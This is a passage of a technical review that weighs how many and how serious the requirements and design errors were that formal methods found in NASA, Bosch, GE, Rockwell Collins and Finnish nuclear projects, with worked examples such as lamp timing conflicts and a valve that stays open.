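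| Study | Pages | Person-months | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station, general approach to faults | 18 | 2 | 15, of which 3 "high-major" |
| Space Station, communications bus | 15 | 1.5 | 4 major, and an unstated number of minor ones |
| Cassini | 85 | 12 | 37, not graded by severity |

The first study took about three weeks of work for each high-major problem it found, and the bus study took under two weeks for each major one. That is little work if the problems were dangerous, but again we can't tell from the labels whether they were. In one of the three high-major problems, the requirements called for checking each measurement against its own limits but not against the other measurements, although the second check was clearly intended. If the programmers had followed the text, the station could have missed a fault in which every reading was acceptable alone but the readings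 contradicted one another.

Many of the 37 issues found for Cassini were not clearly errors. Eleven were undocumented assumptions, all of which were correct. Six concerned terminology. Another ten concerned unlikely situations, such as several monitors of equal priority detecting faults in the same cycle, and the spacecraft engineers had to judge which of these were credible.

Nine of the 37 problems involved consistency or tracing one level of requirements to another, and many of the inconsistencies were significant. In one case, the high-level requirements treated any further fault detected during a response as a symptom of the first fault. Under the detailed requirements, however, the software would cancel that response if a higher-priority fault appeared. A programmer would have had to choose between the two versions, and Easterbrook and colleagues considered the detailed one correct.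 The last of the 37 was a logic error in which a request could wait forever because more urgent ones kept being handled first.

### Writing or proof?

Di Vito found all 86 Shuttle issues while preparing to write the model, writing it or typechecking it, and most appeared before the typechecker ran. He had also intended to prove properties, but put this off because the requirements kept changing, so none of the issues came from theorem proving. He expected later proofs to reveal fewer but subtler problems.

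The first Space Station study included proofs, but the researchers found only one of its three high-major problems by attempting them. They noticed missing requirements to report the progress of a repair while tidying up a flowchart, before they had written any formulas. They noticed the missing comparison between measurements while translating the English. The third problem was that the text didn't make the order of the steps clear, such as whether to make the equipment safe before isolating the fault. The flowchart seemed to imply an order, but the accompanying text warned readers not to infer one. The researchers found this problem when they couldn't prove properties such as "every failure is eventually repaired at some level" without stating an order explicitly.

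Proof contributed least on Cassini. The researchers formulated 24 statements that should follow from the requirements, proved 21 of them and disproved 3. One of the disproofs confirmed the logic error, which they had already found by reading closely. They spent most of the twelve person-months learning to use the theorem prover. The proofs mainly added confidence in the parts that were right, which a count of errors doesn't measure.

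The communications bus is the best example of why it helps to analyze requirements after writing them formally. After turning the requirements into tables, the researchers used automatic tools to look for cases where two different responses applied at once. This revealed a missing check on whether switching to the backup bus was allowed. They then spent two days translating the tables for a model checker, which found that several timing conditions could never be true.

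The software divides time into short frames, and when transmission errors continue it tries a series of recovery actions. Several conditions tested whether it had tried a certain action "in the previous processing frame". But after each action the software waits for it to take effect, and it acts again only once it has detected errors in two consecutive frames, so the earlier action is always more than one frame old by then. Any recovery action that depended on such a test would never have started.

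Easterbrook and colleagues judged the problems found during checking to be more serious than those found during writing, which seems right for the bus. Across all four projects, though, writing produced far more findings than checking, and checking would have been impossible without it. A project that stops after writing gets most of the corrections for less work, but it may miss faults like the one in the timing rules.

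### Would a careful reader have found the same errors?

If most of the errors surface during writing, perhaps the formal language is unnecessary. A patient reader with a checklist might do as well.

Di Vito concedes that lighter methods could have found many of his issues, and that more automation in preparing the documents would have prevented most of the interface problems. A short program that compares the tables would probably catch a missing input without any formal model. In the first Space Station study, many of the findings matched questions that the teams building the system were already beginning to ask.

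The communications bus is the clearest example of a formal check finding an error that an ordinary review had already found. NASA employed an independent team to check the station's software, and Easterbrook and Callahan (1997), in *Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications*, describe how their own work on the bus overlapped with that team's. Their formal check showed that the conditions for any two responses could hold at the same time, because the text had lost the order in which the software was supposed to consider them. The independent team had already reported the missing order after an ordinary review, and the developers issued a corrected draft while Easterbrook and Callahan were still finishing their analysis. They could have done the check much earlier, but had waited for a new release of the tool. Still, this error counts among those that formal checking found, but not among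 those that it added to the findings of ordinary review.

Their reply to the objection is that reading is often not enough to understand a requirement, and they tested this on one long sentence about the bus. It set out when to switch every device on the bus to its backup, and part of it listed four conditions in the form "a, b, c, or d", followed by "and" and a further group of conditions, e. Two of the possible readings are:

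`a & b & (c | d) & e`

`(a | b | c | d) & e`

The first reading matches the one Easterbrook and Callahan eventually chose. The second follows the ordinary grammar of an English list, but one of the four conditions is that a backup controller is available, so whenever e held, that alone would be enough to trigger the switch.

Easterbrook and Callahan gave the sentence to four people, two of whom were experts on the system, and asked each to write it as a table of conditions. All four had used such tables before. Their tables had four different meanings, and the version that Easterbrook and Callahan put together from them differed from all four. If that version is right, all four people were wrong, including both experts. Earlier attempts to agree on one table as a group had been less effective at revealing the differences.

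This is good evidence that a careful reader can misunderstand a requirement without noticing, but it comes from a single experiment with four people and one sentence, which Easterbrook and Callahan describe as perhaps an extreme example. The tables were also a very light kind of formality that requires little training and no theorem prover. The experiment supports writing complicated conditions precisely and having two people do it separately. It doesn't show that a project needs a full formal model to catch such misunderstandings.

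In a draft of their paper, Easterbrook and colleagues write that some of the errors "could not have been detected using conventional approaches". About the bus, they say only that ordinary methods probably would not have found the checking-stage problems during that phase of the project. This weaker claim is easier to believe. Reviewers do miss faults that depend on several rules at once, as they did at Bosch, but simulation or testing might have revealed the impossible timing conditions later. Di Vito likewise reports that the existing review process had not detected many of his issues, but he submitted them while that process was still going on, so a later inspection might have found some of them.

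None of these studies had a comparison group that reviewed the same requirements for the same number of hours without formal tools. They also used analysts from outside the projects, who didn't share the assumptions of the people who wrote the requirements. Easterbrook and colleagues recall that their experts "questioned everything", and attribute this partly to their being outsiders and partly to how explicit a formal model has to be. Outsiders without formal tools might have asked many of the same questions, though they would probably have had less reason to keep asking until every case had an answer.

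## Errors found by automatic checks on sets of requirements

Once a team has written its requirements formally, software can compare all of them at once, before a design exists. This can expose faults that depend on several requirements together, such as the impossible timing conditions on the Space Station's communications bus. However, a tool finds only the kinds of fault that someone has defined mathematically. Apart from one small neural network, the systems in this section contain no AI.

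### Four checks

A "behaviour" in the definitions below is a complete record of a system's inputs and outputs over time. The environment determines the inputs, such as a driver's pressure on a pedal, and the system determines the outputs.

| Check | A set of requirements fails if | A pair that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | no behaviour satisfies all of them | (1) The lamps are always on. (2) The lamps go off within 5 seconds of start-up. |
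| Vacuity | the condition of some requirement never arises in any behaviour that satisfies the whole set | (1) If the lamp test is on, the lamps come on within 10 seconds. (2) The lamp test is never on. |
| Real-time consistency | some finite sequence of events breaks no requirement, but every possible continuation of it does | (1) If the lamp test is on, the lamps come on within 10 seconds. (2) If the lamp test is on, the lamps stay off for at least 6 seconds. |
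| Realisability | no system can satisfy all of them for every input the environment may give | (1) When someone presses "start", the valve opens at once. (2) When someone presses "emergency", the valve closes at once. |

Consistency is the easiest check to pass. *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Post and Hoenicke, 2012) illustrates inconsistency with two requirements on a test signal: once the signal comes on, it must stay on for at least 5 seconds and for at most 3. By the definition above, this pair is consistent, because a signal that never comes on satisfies both. The vacuity check is meant for such cases. A requirement whose condition never arises contradicts nothing, but engineers would be unlikely to write it if they knew this, so the set probably contains a mistake.

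Realisability takes account of who controls what. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, define it using A for what the requirements assume about the environment and G for what they demand of the system. If s is the system's present state and a is the next input, then

`Viable(s) = for every a: if A(s, a), then there is an s′ such that G(s, a, s′) and Viable(s′)`

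The set is realisable if at least one permitted starting state is viable. The definition of "viable" refers to itself because each response must leave the system able to respond to every later input.

The valve pair simplifies two requirements for a liquid mixer that Mavridou and colleagues use as their example. The pair is consistent but not realisable, because the system cannot stop anyone from pressing both buttons together. The same is true of the autopilot requirements, which can call for STANDBY and NOMINAL at once.

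The valve pair also passes the real-time check, which looks for a sequence of events that has not yet violated any requirement but can only continue in ways that violate one. The pair has no such sequence because, until someone presses both buttons, it is always possible that nobody will. A set can also fail the real-time check and still be realisable. Suppose that lamps must stay on for at least 5 seconds once they are on, and must go off within 1 second of a stop command. If a stop command arrives one second after the lamps come on, the system must violate one of the requirements, but a system that never turns the lamps on satisfies both. Mavridou and colleagues remark that an unrealisable set is always real-time inconsistent, but under Post and Hoenicke's definition the valve pair is an exception. A project that runs only one of the two checks can therefore miss faults that the other would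 find.

### Two lamp requirements, second by second

The third pair in the table comes from Post and Hoenicke. An engineer reading it would probably picture a brief test signal. If the signal lasts from second 4 to second 5, the lamps must stay off until second 11 and come on by second 14, so they have three seconds in which to come on.

Now suppose that the signal lasts for six seconds. The first requirement sets a deadline when the signal comes on, and this deadline doesn't move. The second requirement applies at every moment when the signal is on, so the end of the compulsory dark period keeps moving back:

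| Time (seconds) | Test signal | Lamps must be on by | Lamps must stay off until at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | comes on | 14 | 10 |
| 6 | on | 14 | 12 |
| 8 | on | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | goes off | 14 | 16 |

At second 9 the lamps are off and the system has not yet broken any requirement. The deadline is second 14. But the signal is still on, so the lamps must stay off until at least second 15, and the system will break one of the requirements whatever it does next. The same happens with any signal longer than four seconds, because the length of the signal plus 6 is then more than 10. A tester who used only signals of four seconds or less would never see the fault.

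Counting the ten seconds from the end of the signal resolves the conflict for a single signal of any length, but the requirements can still conflict if the signal comes back. The lamps then have to stay off for six seconds after the signal ends and come on within ten. Suppose the signal ends at second 10 and returns from second 15 to second 16. After the first signal, the lamps must be on by second 20, but after the second, they must stay off until second 22.

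### Sixteen components at Bosch

Post, who worked at Bosch, and Hoenicke ran the first three checks on requirements from the company's car projects. They picked projects from five areas, including driver assistance and engine control, and asked the engineers on each project for one to four representative sets of requirements. The sets covered 16 software components and contained 497 requirements, which reviewers had already examined extensively. Post and Hoenicke rewrote the requirements in a restricted form of English, agreed on their meaning with the engineers responsible, and used a tool to translate the result into logic.

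The consistency check finished on 14 components and found no inconsistencies. Post and Hoenicke guess that the manual reviews had already removed any, but it may also be because the check is easy to pass. The real-time check found faults in seven of the same 14 components, including the three smallest, which had only nine or ten requirements each.

The vacuity check found one fault. Under one requirement, the car had to start recovering energy from braking if the accelerator pedal was at 0 and the driver pressed the brake. Another requirement gave the pedal's range as "between 0 and 100", but its formula excluded both ends, so the pedal could never be at 0 and the first requirement could never apply. Post and Hoenicke reworded the range to include both ends, which they describe as a minor change.

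Post and Hoenicke report eight errors that nobody had known about. This is the number of failed checks, and the number of separate faults may be higher. After a repair, the tool often found another timing conflict in the same component, and some components took up to ten rounds. In one component with ten requirements, they deleted two, changed five and added seven, and this counts as one error. They made the repairs themselves and don't say whether the projects adopted them. They also give no severity ratings, so it is unclear whether any of the eight could have caused harm. The reviews had found none of the eight, but later testing might have exposed some of them.

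Writing a requirement in the restricted English took two to three minutes on average, most of it spent understanding the original. For 497 requirements this comes to between 17 and 25 hours, or two to three hours for each reported error. On the later Bosch defect figures, formalisation would save more time than it takes even at eight minutes per requirement. But the two to three minutes don't include finding and repairing the faults, which could be slow when it took ten rounds. Most of the engineers also had trouble reading the sequences of events that the tool produced, and Post and Hoenicke recommend that only a trained requirements engineer run the checks. More recently, Carvalho (2025), in *An approach towards rigorous specification and verification of requirements*, used NASA's FRET on requirements for updating car software remotely and concluded that FRET's users still need training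 in formal logic.

The longest check took 1 hour and 32 minutes on an ordinary PC. The computer ran out of memory on two components, with 48 and 58 requirements, but could handle two components with 81. The difficulty depends less on the number of requirements than on how closely they are connected. Requirements that constrain one another rule out many combinations of values, which leaves the tool less to search. Because the same connections make a document hard for people to review, the tool often worked best on the documents that reviewers struggle with most. Post and Hoenicke still doubted that their tool could check all the requirements of a whole system at once.

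Their 16 components extend the samples of six and eleven in two 2011 papers, so adding up the errors from all three papers would probably count some more than once.

### Conflicts and gaps at a single moment

Some tools ask simpler questions about one output at a time. They look for situations in which two requirements give an output different values, and for situations in which no requirement gives it a value at all. Moitra, Siu and colleagues, in *Towards Development of Complete and Conflict-Free Requirements*, describe how General Electric's tool ASSERT does this, using an aircraft engine's pressure sensor as an example. The sensor has two channels, and the software must set a fault flag when their readings are too far apart:

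1. Set the flag to true when the readings differ by 15 or more and the sensor's status is good.
2. Set the flag to false when the readings differ by 15 or less.

ASSERT reports a conflict when the difference is exactly 15. After the engineer changes "15 or more" to "more than 15", ASSERT reports a gap, because neither requirement applies if the difference is more than 15 and the status is not good. The engineer then has to add a third requirement for that case.

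GE has used ASSERT on several projects, including an avionics project with more than 500 requirements and another that ended with 1,002 requirements in which the tool found no errors. A complete analysis of the 1,002 requirements took less than half an hour, partly because they were divided into groups, one for each output. Moitra and colleagues do not say how many errors the tool found along the way, how serious they were or how many hours the work took. The engineers had corrected the 1,002 requirements repeatedly, so we would expect a final count of zero however many errors they had fixed.

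Moitra and colleagues claim that ASSERT gives no false alarms, because it reports an error only when it has a proof. They add that when it can neither prove nor disprove that the requirements are sound, as sometimes happens, it reports a potential error. An engineer has to spend time on each potential error, so any account of false alarms should include them, but Moitra and colleagues don't say how many there were.

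The US Naval Research Laboratory's method, SCR, checks requirements written as tables for the same two kinds of fault. Each row states which event changes a value and in which mode, and a consistency checker searches for missing cases and conflicting rows. Companies including Lockheed and Rockwell-Collins have used SCR to write requirements. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer (1997), in *Applying the SCR Requirements Method to a Simple Autopilot*, tried it on a simplified control panel for the Boeing 737's autopilot. According to the English description, the pilot could switch off the flight-path mode by pressing its button again, and one of three modes had to be on at all times. Switching off one mode must therefore start another, but the description doesn't specify which.

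Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer found several other omissions and inconsistencies, which they sort by kind, not severity. Their exercise shows how the tables lead to questions, but not how many errors to expect in practice, because the description came from an earlier demonstration of formal methods and was deliberately incomplete. They also answered each question with what they call an educated guess, which engineers who knew the real autopilot would have had to review, so all their findings are unconfirmed in the terms used here.

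### The Lockheed Martin problems

Realisability is harder to check than any of the above, as NASA's results on the Lockheed Martin challenge problems show. The ten problems have 74 requirements, and Mavridou and colleagues formalised 69 of them in their first study. Of the other five, one was trivial, one was outside the model and one needed a kind of condition that FRET didn't support. The last two were so unclear that the team could not interpret them even with a control engineer's help. These two can reasonably be counted as errors in the requirements, but no automatic check could have found them because the team could not formalise them.

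In that study the team compared the requirements with designs. In 2021 Mavridou and colleagues checked the requirements alone and reported results for six of the problems. They used two algorithms, JSyn and JSyn-vg:

| Problem | Requirements | JSyn | JSyn-vg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-up autopilot | 13 | Unrealisable (0.4 seconds) | Unrealisable (25 minutes) |
| Aeroplane with autopilot | 13 | Undecided | No answer in 12 hours |
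| Control-loop regulators | 10 | Undecided | Realisable (100 seconds) |
| Monitor for three redundant signals | 6 | Unrealisable (3 seconds) | Realisable (4 minutes) |
| Control-surface allocator | 5 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Neural network | 4 | Undecided | Undecided |

The algorithms give different results for the signal monitor. JSyn is reliable when it reports that a set of requirements is realisable, but it can be wrong when it reports that one is unrealisable, so its result for the monitor is almost certainly a false alarm. A team that had run only JSyn, the faster algorithm, might have spent days looking for a conflict that didn't exist.

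Of the six sets, one is unrealisable and two are realisable. The check gave no overall answer for the other three, which contain 22 requirements in total. One of these three sets covers the neural network, the only learned component. Non-linear arithmetic, such as multiplying one variable by another, is common in flight control and particularly difficult for the solvers.

Mavridou and colleagues simplified the problems by dividing each set into groups that share no outputs. If the assumptions concern only the inputs, the whole set is realisable exactly when every group is. For the pull-up autopilot, this cut JSyn-vg's time from 25 minutes to under 7 seconds. They also found that two of the three groups were unrealisable, so the 13 requirements contain at least two separate conflicts. For the aeroplane with autopilot, two of the three groups were realisable and the third remained undecided.

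Nobody at Lockheed Martin appears to have confirmed the conflicts, and the study doesn't rate their severity. The company wrote the problems to test formal tools, so they are a poor guide to how often such conflicts occur in requirements for real aircraft. The study also examined the requirements for part of a drug-infusion pump, a research design from a project that included the US Food and Drug Administration. These were unrealisable too, but an earlier study had already found this.

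### Alarms about the environment

A realisability check allows the environment to do anything that the requirements don't rule out. For example, it may allow both buttons on the mixer to be pressed at once, or an aeroplane to roll through 90 degrees in a fortieth of a second. If the real environment never does such things, the tool has raised a false alarm about the system, even though its result is correct for the formulas. This usually happens because nobody has written down a fact that every engineer on the project knows.

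One Bosch requirement was that if a component couldn't measure the voltage itself, it should use the value it received over the car's data network. An engineer who rewrote this formally added the condition that the network is not switched off. The English text had left this out, presumably because it was obvious. Without the condition, the component would have to use a value that sometimes isn't there.

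An assumption can also be present but in the wrong place. In a NASA flight control system, Mavridou and colleagues found that one of ten requirements for selecting output signals was impossible to meet, even when considered alone. It was listed as something the system had to guarantee, but it mentioned only inputs, which the system doesn't control. Most likely, someone had labelled an assumption about the incoming signals as a requirement. If so, moving it to the list of assumptions would stop the check from flagging it.

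To judge an alarm, an engineer needs to see what the environment did to cause it. When a set of requirements is unrealisable, a tool can work out a counterstrategy, a plan for choosing inputs that makes every possible system violate the requirements. Counterstrategies can be large and hard to follow, so Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem (2009) first remove the requirements and variables that have nothing to do with the problem, and then look for a single sequence of inputs that is enough to cause a failure. For the mixer, that sequence is one step in which someone presses both buttons, and anyone who knows the control panel can say at once whether this is possible.

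Suppose it is impossible, because the panel has a mechanical interlock. The team can then add an assumption:

`G !(start & emergency)`

The conflict disappears, and it is debatable whether the tool has found an error. Arguably it has not, since the mixer would have worked correctly without any changes. But the requirements could also be called incomplete, because they depended on an interlock that they didn't mention. Another team could check the requirements, find nothing against replacing the panel with a touchscreen, and create a real hazard by doing so.

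Whether a missing assumption counts as a requirement error should probably depend on whether the assumption is true and whether anyone is responsible for keeping it true. If people can press both buttons together, the contradiction is real and counts as an error. If the interlock exists but the people who maintain the panel don't know that the valve depends on it, the omission could later cause harm, so it should count too. If the assumption is a law of physics, or another document already guarantees it, the finding has improved the paperwork and is better reported separately. The Cassini study similarly listed its eleven undocumented but correct assumptions in their own category. The Bosch study doesn't make this distinction. Some of the seven requirements that Post and Hoenicke added to one component may have been assumptions of this kind, in which case the component's timing conflict might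 never have occurred in a car.

Adding an assumption also weakens the requirements in a way that a count of errors does not show. Under the definition of realisability, the requirements no longer restrict the system once the environment breaks an assumption. If the interlock failed and someone pressed both buttons, a mixer that left the valve open permanently would still comply. The team could instead change the first requirement so that "start" opens the valve only if nobody is pressing "emergency". This removes the same conflict and keeps the valve safe when the interlock fails. But a project that made this change would probably report a corrected error, while one that added the assumption might report a false alarm. If a team adds assumptions that contradict one another, any set of requirements becomes realisable, because no input can satisfy all the assumptions and so the system never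 has to do anything.

### Wrong requirements and missing ones

A set of requirements can pass every check and still describe the wrong system. For example, one rule for Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer's autopilot panel says that when the pilot engages any mode other than speed mode, all the other displays must go back to showing current values. But speed mode can be on at the same time as another mode. If the pilot selected a speed and then engaged a second mode, the rule would remove the selected speed from the display while speed mode was still on. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer recognised the mistake by thinking about what a pilot would need to see. A program could follow the rule, so the rule could pass all four checks.

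Fixes made in response to a tool's report can be wrong in the same way. After ASSERT reports the gap in the pressure sensor's requirements, the engineer can close it by setting the fault flag to true or to false. Either choice passes the check, although only one may be right for the engine. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer had to fill in missing units for the autopilot panel and assumed that airspeed was in feet per second, whereas airliners display it in knots. Their tables would be equally consistent whichever unit they used.

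Könighofer and colleagues show that the methods for explaining why a set of requirements is unrealisable can also explain a conflict between a specification and what its designers intended. This helps an engineer who already suspects a mistake. However, someone must first express the intention formally, and a person who has misunderstood what the system is for will repeat the misunderstanding there.

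Automatic checks are even less able to find missing requirements, unless these are missing cases for an output that the set already mentions, like the fault flag. If nobody has written that the pilot must receive a warning when the pressure sensor fails, the set contains no output for that warning, so ASSERT and SCR have no missing case to report.

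## Errors found by checking designs against requirements

A design can violate its requirements even when those requirements pass every check described so far. An analyst looks for such violations by running a model checker on a model of the design, as the NASA team did with the Lockheed Martin practice problems. Most of the work in this section concerns real products, either cockpit equipment made in the United States or the control systems of nuclear reactors in Finland, and none of these systems has a learned component.

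### From a diagram to a verdict

VTT, a Finnish state-owned research company, has used model checking on nuclear control systems since 2008. Engineers draw the logic of these systems as function block diagrams, in which lines carry signals between boxes. Each box does one small job, such as comparing a temperature with a limit, storing an operator's button press or holding a signal on for ten seconds. *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation* (Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman, 2021) describes how VTT turns such a diagram into a model.

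The analysts choose which functions to model and collect the requirements on them, sometimes from a user manual. They write a short piece of code for each type of block and connect the blocks as the diagram shows. Suppliers often don't share their code for the blocks, so the analysts have to work from written descriptions. To catch misreadings, two people can code the same block separately and compare the results. Finally, the analysts translate the requirements into temporal logic and run the checker. Running the checker is the only fully automatic step.

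Most requirements describe what a system should do when there is a need for it. If `request` means that the conditions for starting a pump hold, and `start` means that the system starts it, the usual property is

`G(request => start)`

A system that also started the pump at random would satisfy this, as long as it never missed a request. To rule out unwanted starts, the analyst reverses the arrow, and adds the operator O ("once") if the start may come some time after the request:

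`G(start => request)` or `G(start => O request)`

Engineers call an unwanted start a spurious actuation. In a reactor it can stop other safety systems from working properly, but requirements documents seldom forbid it, perhaps because the prohibition seems obvious or is hard to test. One request satisfies the version with O permanently, so the pump could start again a month later for no reason without violating it. Pakonen and colleagues also give a stricter property, under which each start needs a new request since the last one ended.

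When the checker returns a counterexample, the analyst has to find out whether the real design would behave the same way. If it wouldn't, the model is wrong. If it would, the written requirement may not forbid the behaviour, in which case the analyst has mistranslated the requirement. If the requirement does forbid it, the engineers have to decide whether to change the design or the requirement.

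VTT's analysts correct their own mistakes and run the checker again. They report an issue only when they have read the documents closely and can find no explanation except a problem in the design. They use "design" loosely, since two of VTT's first 40 "design issues", listed in *Practical applications of model checking in the Finnish nuclear industry* (Pakonen, Tahvonen and colleagues, 2017), are incorrect requirements. Neither paper says how many counterexamples came from the analysts' own mistakes, so we can't calculate what share of counterexamples revealed real issues.

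Analysts notice a mistake that causes a false alarm, but they can also make one mistake in the model and another in the property, so that the wrong property holds for the wrong model and a real error stays hidden. Pakonen and colleagues list this as a limit of their method. There is therefore stronger evidence that the errors VTT confirmed are real than that everything else it checked is sound.

The checker also doesn't look for the most likely way for something to go wrong. *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) describes a safety function that uses a high set point while the temperature is high. Once the temperature is normal again, the operator should be able to reset the function to a low set point. In the checker's counterexample, the reset fails because the operator presses the button in the same processing cycle, a small fraction of a second, in which the temperature becomes normal.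 Engineers could have dismissed this as an unlikely coincidence, but the analyst found a more probable route to the same fault. The operator presses reset while the temperature is still high, which would be odd but needs no exact timing.

### Flight guidance at Rockwell Collins

Some early work in avionics concerned TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. A group at the University of California at Irvine developed a formal language, RSML, and wrote the requirements in it, and the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted the result as the official specification. Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, translated part of the specification for a model checker and analysed several properties. They wanted to see whether the method could cope with a large software specification, not to count errors.

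Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl (2003) report in *Proving the Shalls* that the most common source of errors in the TCAS II specification was a feature of RSML that required writers to state explicitly how one event triggers another. Researchers at the University of Minnesota removed this feature, and Miller and colleagues used the new version of RSML in a joint study by the university, NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins.

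The study covered a flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired ones and works out how the aircraft should pitch and roll. The system has many modes, such as holding a heading or approaching a runway, and its mode logic decides which of them are active. Rockwell Collins had used this example in several earlier studies, but those either involved little formal analysis or used a separate model built by hand for the proofs. This time the engineers reviewed and simulated a single model, and software translated that same model for the model checker. The model ran to roughly 160 pages and was about as large and complex as one for a real product, but it didn't describe a system in service.

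Miller and colleagues started with a list of requirements written as "shall" statements in ordinary English. While building the model, they revised some that were unclear or "just wrong". They then translated all 281 into temporal logic, most in a few minutes each, and the checker could check the whole set in less than an hour. It found several errors that simulation had missed.

One of the requirements was that if Heading Select mode is off, it must come on when the pilot presses the HDG switch. In the form that Miller and colleagues used for such requirements, this is

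`G(!heading_select => X(hdg_pressed => heading_select))`

The checker found two ways to violate the requirement. Another event could arrive at the same moment as the switch press and take precedence over it. Also, the system has a left and a right side, one of which is usually only a backup that copies the other, and the backup ignored the switch. Miller and colleagues decided that in both cases the model was right and the requirement was wrong. They added the conditions that this side is active and that no higher-priority event occurs at the same time. The first condition probably added little, since the engineers already knew about the backup. The second required someone to define which events have priority.

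Simultaneous events, such as the pilot pressing a switch just as the system picked up a navigation signal, also exposed faults in the model. Some combinations put it into an unsafe state. The checker also found several ways for two modes to be active when only one should be, or for none to be active when one had to be. Each of the 21 relevant inputs could either change or stay the same in a single step, giving 2²¹, or about two million, possible combinations, too many for a person to consider one at a time.

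The team corrected the model by ranking the events and allowing a response only to the highest-ranked one at each step. They later relaxed this rule where the order made no difference, and ended with three chains of priorities, the longest with eleven levels. This changed the design substantially, and they write that they could never have convinced themselves it was still safe without formal verification.

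Miller and colleagues also used a theorem prover to look for pilot inputs that the system ignores, because a pilot who presses a switch and sees no effect may misunderstand what the aircraft is doing. They tried to prove that pressing the flight director switch always turns the guidance cues on the pilot's display on or off, unless a higher-priority event occurs. The proof failed because the switch does nothing when the cues are on and the aircraft is flying too fast. They added this exception to the theorem and completed the proof without changing the model. An analyst who counted failed proofs would have counted this as an error, although the system may have been behaving as its designers wanted.

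The study gives no total for its "several errors" and doesn't rate their severity, so it helps little in estimating how many serious errors verification finds. The unsafe states could well have been serious in a real aircraft. But Miller and colleagues note that practising engineers have developed defensive coding practices because they know how hard it is to foresee every such case. Programmers might therefore have prevented some of the faults without knowing they were in the design.

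### Ninety-eight errors in a display manager

Rockwell Collins later used model checking on a product, the ADGS-2100, which runs the cockpit displays of airliners. Its display manager decides which information appears on which screen, and must move the most important information to another screen when something fails. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) reports that the company checked 563 properties and found 98 errors.

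These errors were in early versions of the design models, which the engineers were still changing. Finding errors early helps the project because they are usually cheap to correct then, but it makes the number hard to interpret. Later reviews and tests would presumably have caught some of the 98, perhaps most of them. The study doesn't show what share those reviews and tests would have missed. The US Air Force addressed that question in another project by comparing model checking directly with testing.

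The 98 errors also don't have severity ratings. A fault in the display manager could leave the crew without critical flight information, but not every error would necessarily have that effect. One might blank the main flight display after a failure, while another might briefly put a map on the wrong screen. The number of serious errors could therefore be much smaller than 98.

### Twelve years of work on Finnish reactors

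VTT's nuclear work gives a better picture of what model checking finds late in a project. By 2020 it had produced 66 confirmed issues in three plant projects:

| Project | Client | What VTT checked |
|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, a new reactor | STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator | Selected functions of the protection system, and the system that decides which commands take priority |
| Loviisa 1 and 2, new digital controls for reactors that started up in 1977 and 1980 | The utility Fortum | Selected functions of seven systems, including the one that shuts down the reactor |
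| Hanhikivi 1, a planned reactor | The utility Fennovoima | Successive versions of the early diagrams that define the plant's safety functions |

At Loviisa, the analysts sometimes had trouble finding requirements to check. Fortum's engineers note that in a renewal project the original requirements may exist only as logic diagrams. Even well-documented requirements for the old analogue equipment don't cover questions that arise only with digital systems, such as what a signal's value should be at start-up or how to handle a reading marked invalid. Several of the issues VTT found concern these questions.

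In *Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking*, Pakonen (2021) writes that most of the designs had already been through testing or other conventional checks. Those checks therefore missed most of the errors that VTT found, unless the errors came mainly from the minority of untested designs. The Hanhikivi diagrams, for example, were for a plant at an early stage, with no finished system to test.

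Pakonen published two analyses of the 66 issues in 2021, one in June and one in November. One issue can have several of these features:

| Feature of the issue | June | November |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious actuation | 22 | 22 |
| Needs very exact timing, to within milliseconds | 20 | 21 |
| Involves a mistaken or badly timed human action | 18 | 19 |
| Needs physically unlikely inputs | – | 14 |
| Arises from the interaction of several systems | 8 | – |
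| Involves the handling of invalid signals | – | 6 |
| Leaves the logic permanently frozen | 5 | 5 |

The counts in the two analyses differ by one issue for timing and one for human actions. In June Pakonen mentions only operators, while in November he includes maintenance staff, which may explain the second difference. Neither difference affects any conclusion, but they show that the same person may classify the same issues differently the second time.

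VTT had found 40 issues by 2016 and 57 by 2019, according to earlier papers in the series. The share that needed exact timing fell from 42% of the first 40 to about 30% of all 66, so most of the later issues did not need it. This may be because VTT was checking more designs at an early stage, before anyone had removed the easier errors, but the papers don't break the totals down by project.

VTT's latest total is over a hundred issues, according to Pakonen's doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025). The total includes VTT's work on railways, so not all of the increase since 2020 comes from nuclear work. *Formal safety assessment methods in Olkiluoto 1&2 NPP* (Pakonen, Tuominen and colleagues, 2025) reports "several issues" from a project to renew the controls of two older reactors. These again include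 spurious actuations, contradictory commands and frozen logic.

### A valve that stays open

Pakonen's November paper includes seven of the 66 issues in simplified form, with the details changed to hide which plant they came from. One concerns a valve that must open when the pressure is high and certain other conditions hold. When the pressure returns to normal, the logic must close the valve again. The property is

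`G((cond & high_p & X(cond & !high_p)) => X(close & !open))`

`cond` means that the other conditions hold, and `high_p` means that the pressure is high. At the step where the pressure stops being high while the other conditions still hold, the logic must command the valve to close and must not command it to open.

A block in the diagram responds to each fall in pressure with a pulse that lasts ten seconds. While this pulse is running, the block can't respond to another fall. The checker took 0.17 seconds to find a sequence in which this matters. The times below are illustrative:

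| Time (seconds) | Pressure | Other conditions hold | What the logic does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Becomes high | No | Leaves the valve closed |
| 2 | Returns to normal | No | Starts a ten-second closing pulse |
| 5 | Becomes high again | Yes | Opens the valve |
| 8 | Returns to normal | Yes | Doesn't react, because the first pulse hasn't ended |

The valve is now open although the pressure is normal, and the rest of the first pulse doesn't close it. Pakonen counts this as a spurious actuation because the valve is in its emergency position without a reason.

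Testing could miss the fault. A tester would probably raise the pressure, check that the valve opens, lower the pressure and check that it closes. If more than ten seconds pass between these changes, the logic works correctly. The fault appears only when the pressure rises and falls twice in quick succession and the other conditions are absent the first time and present the second.

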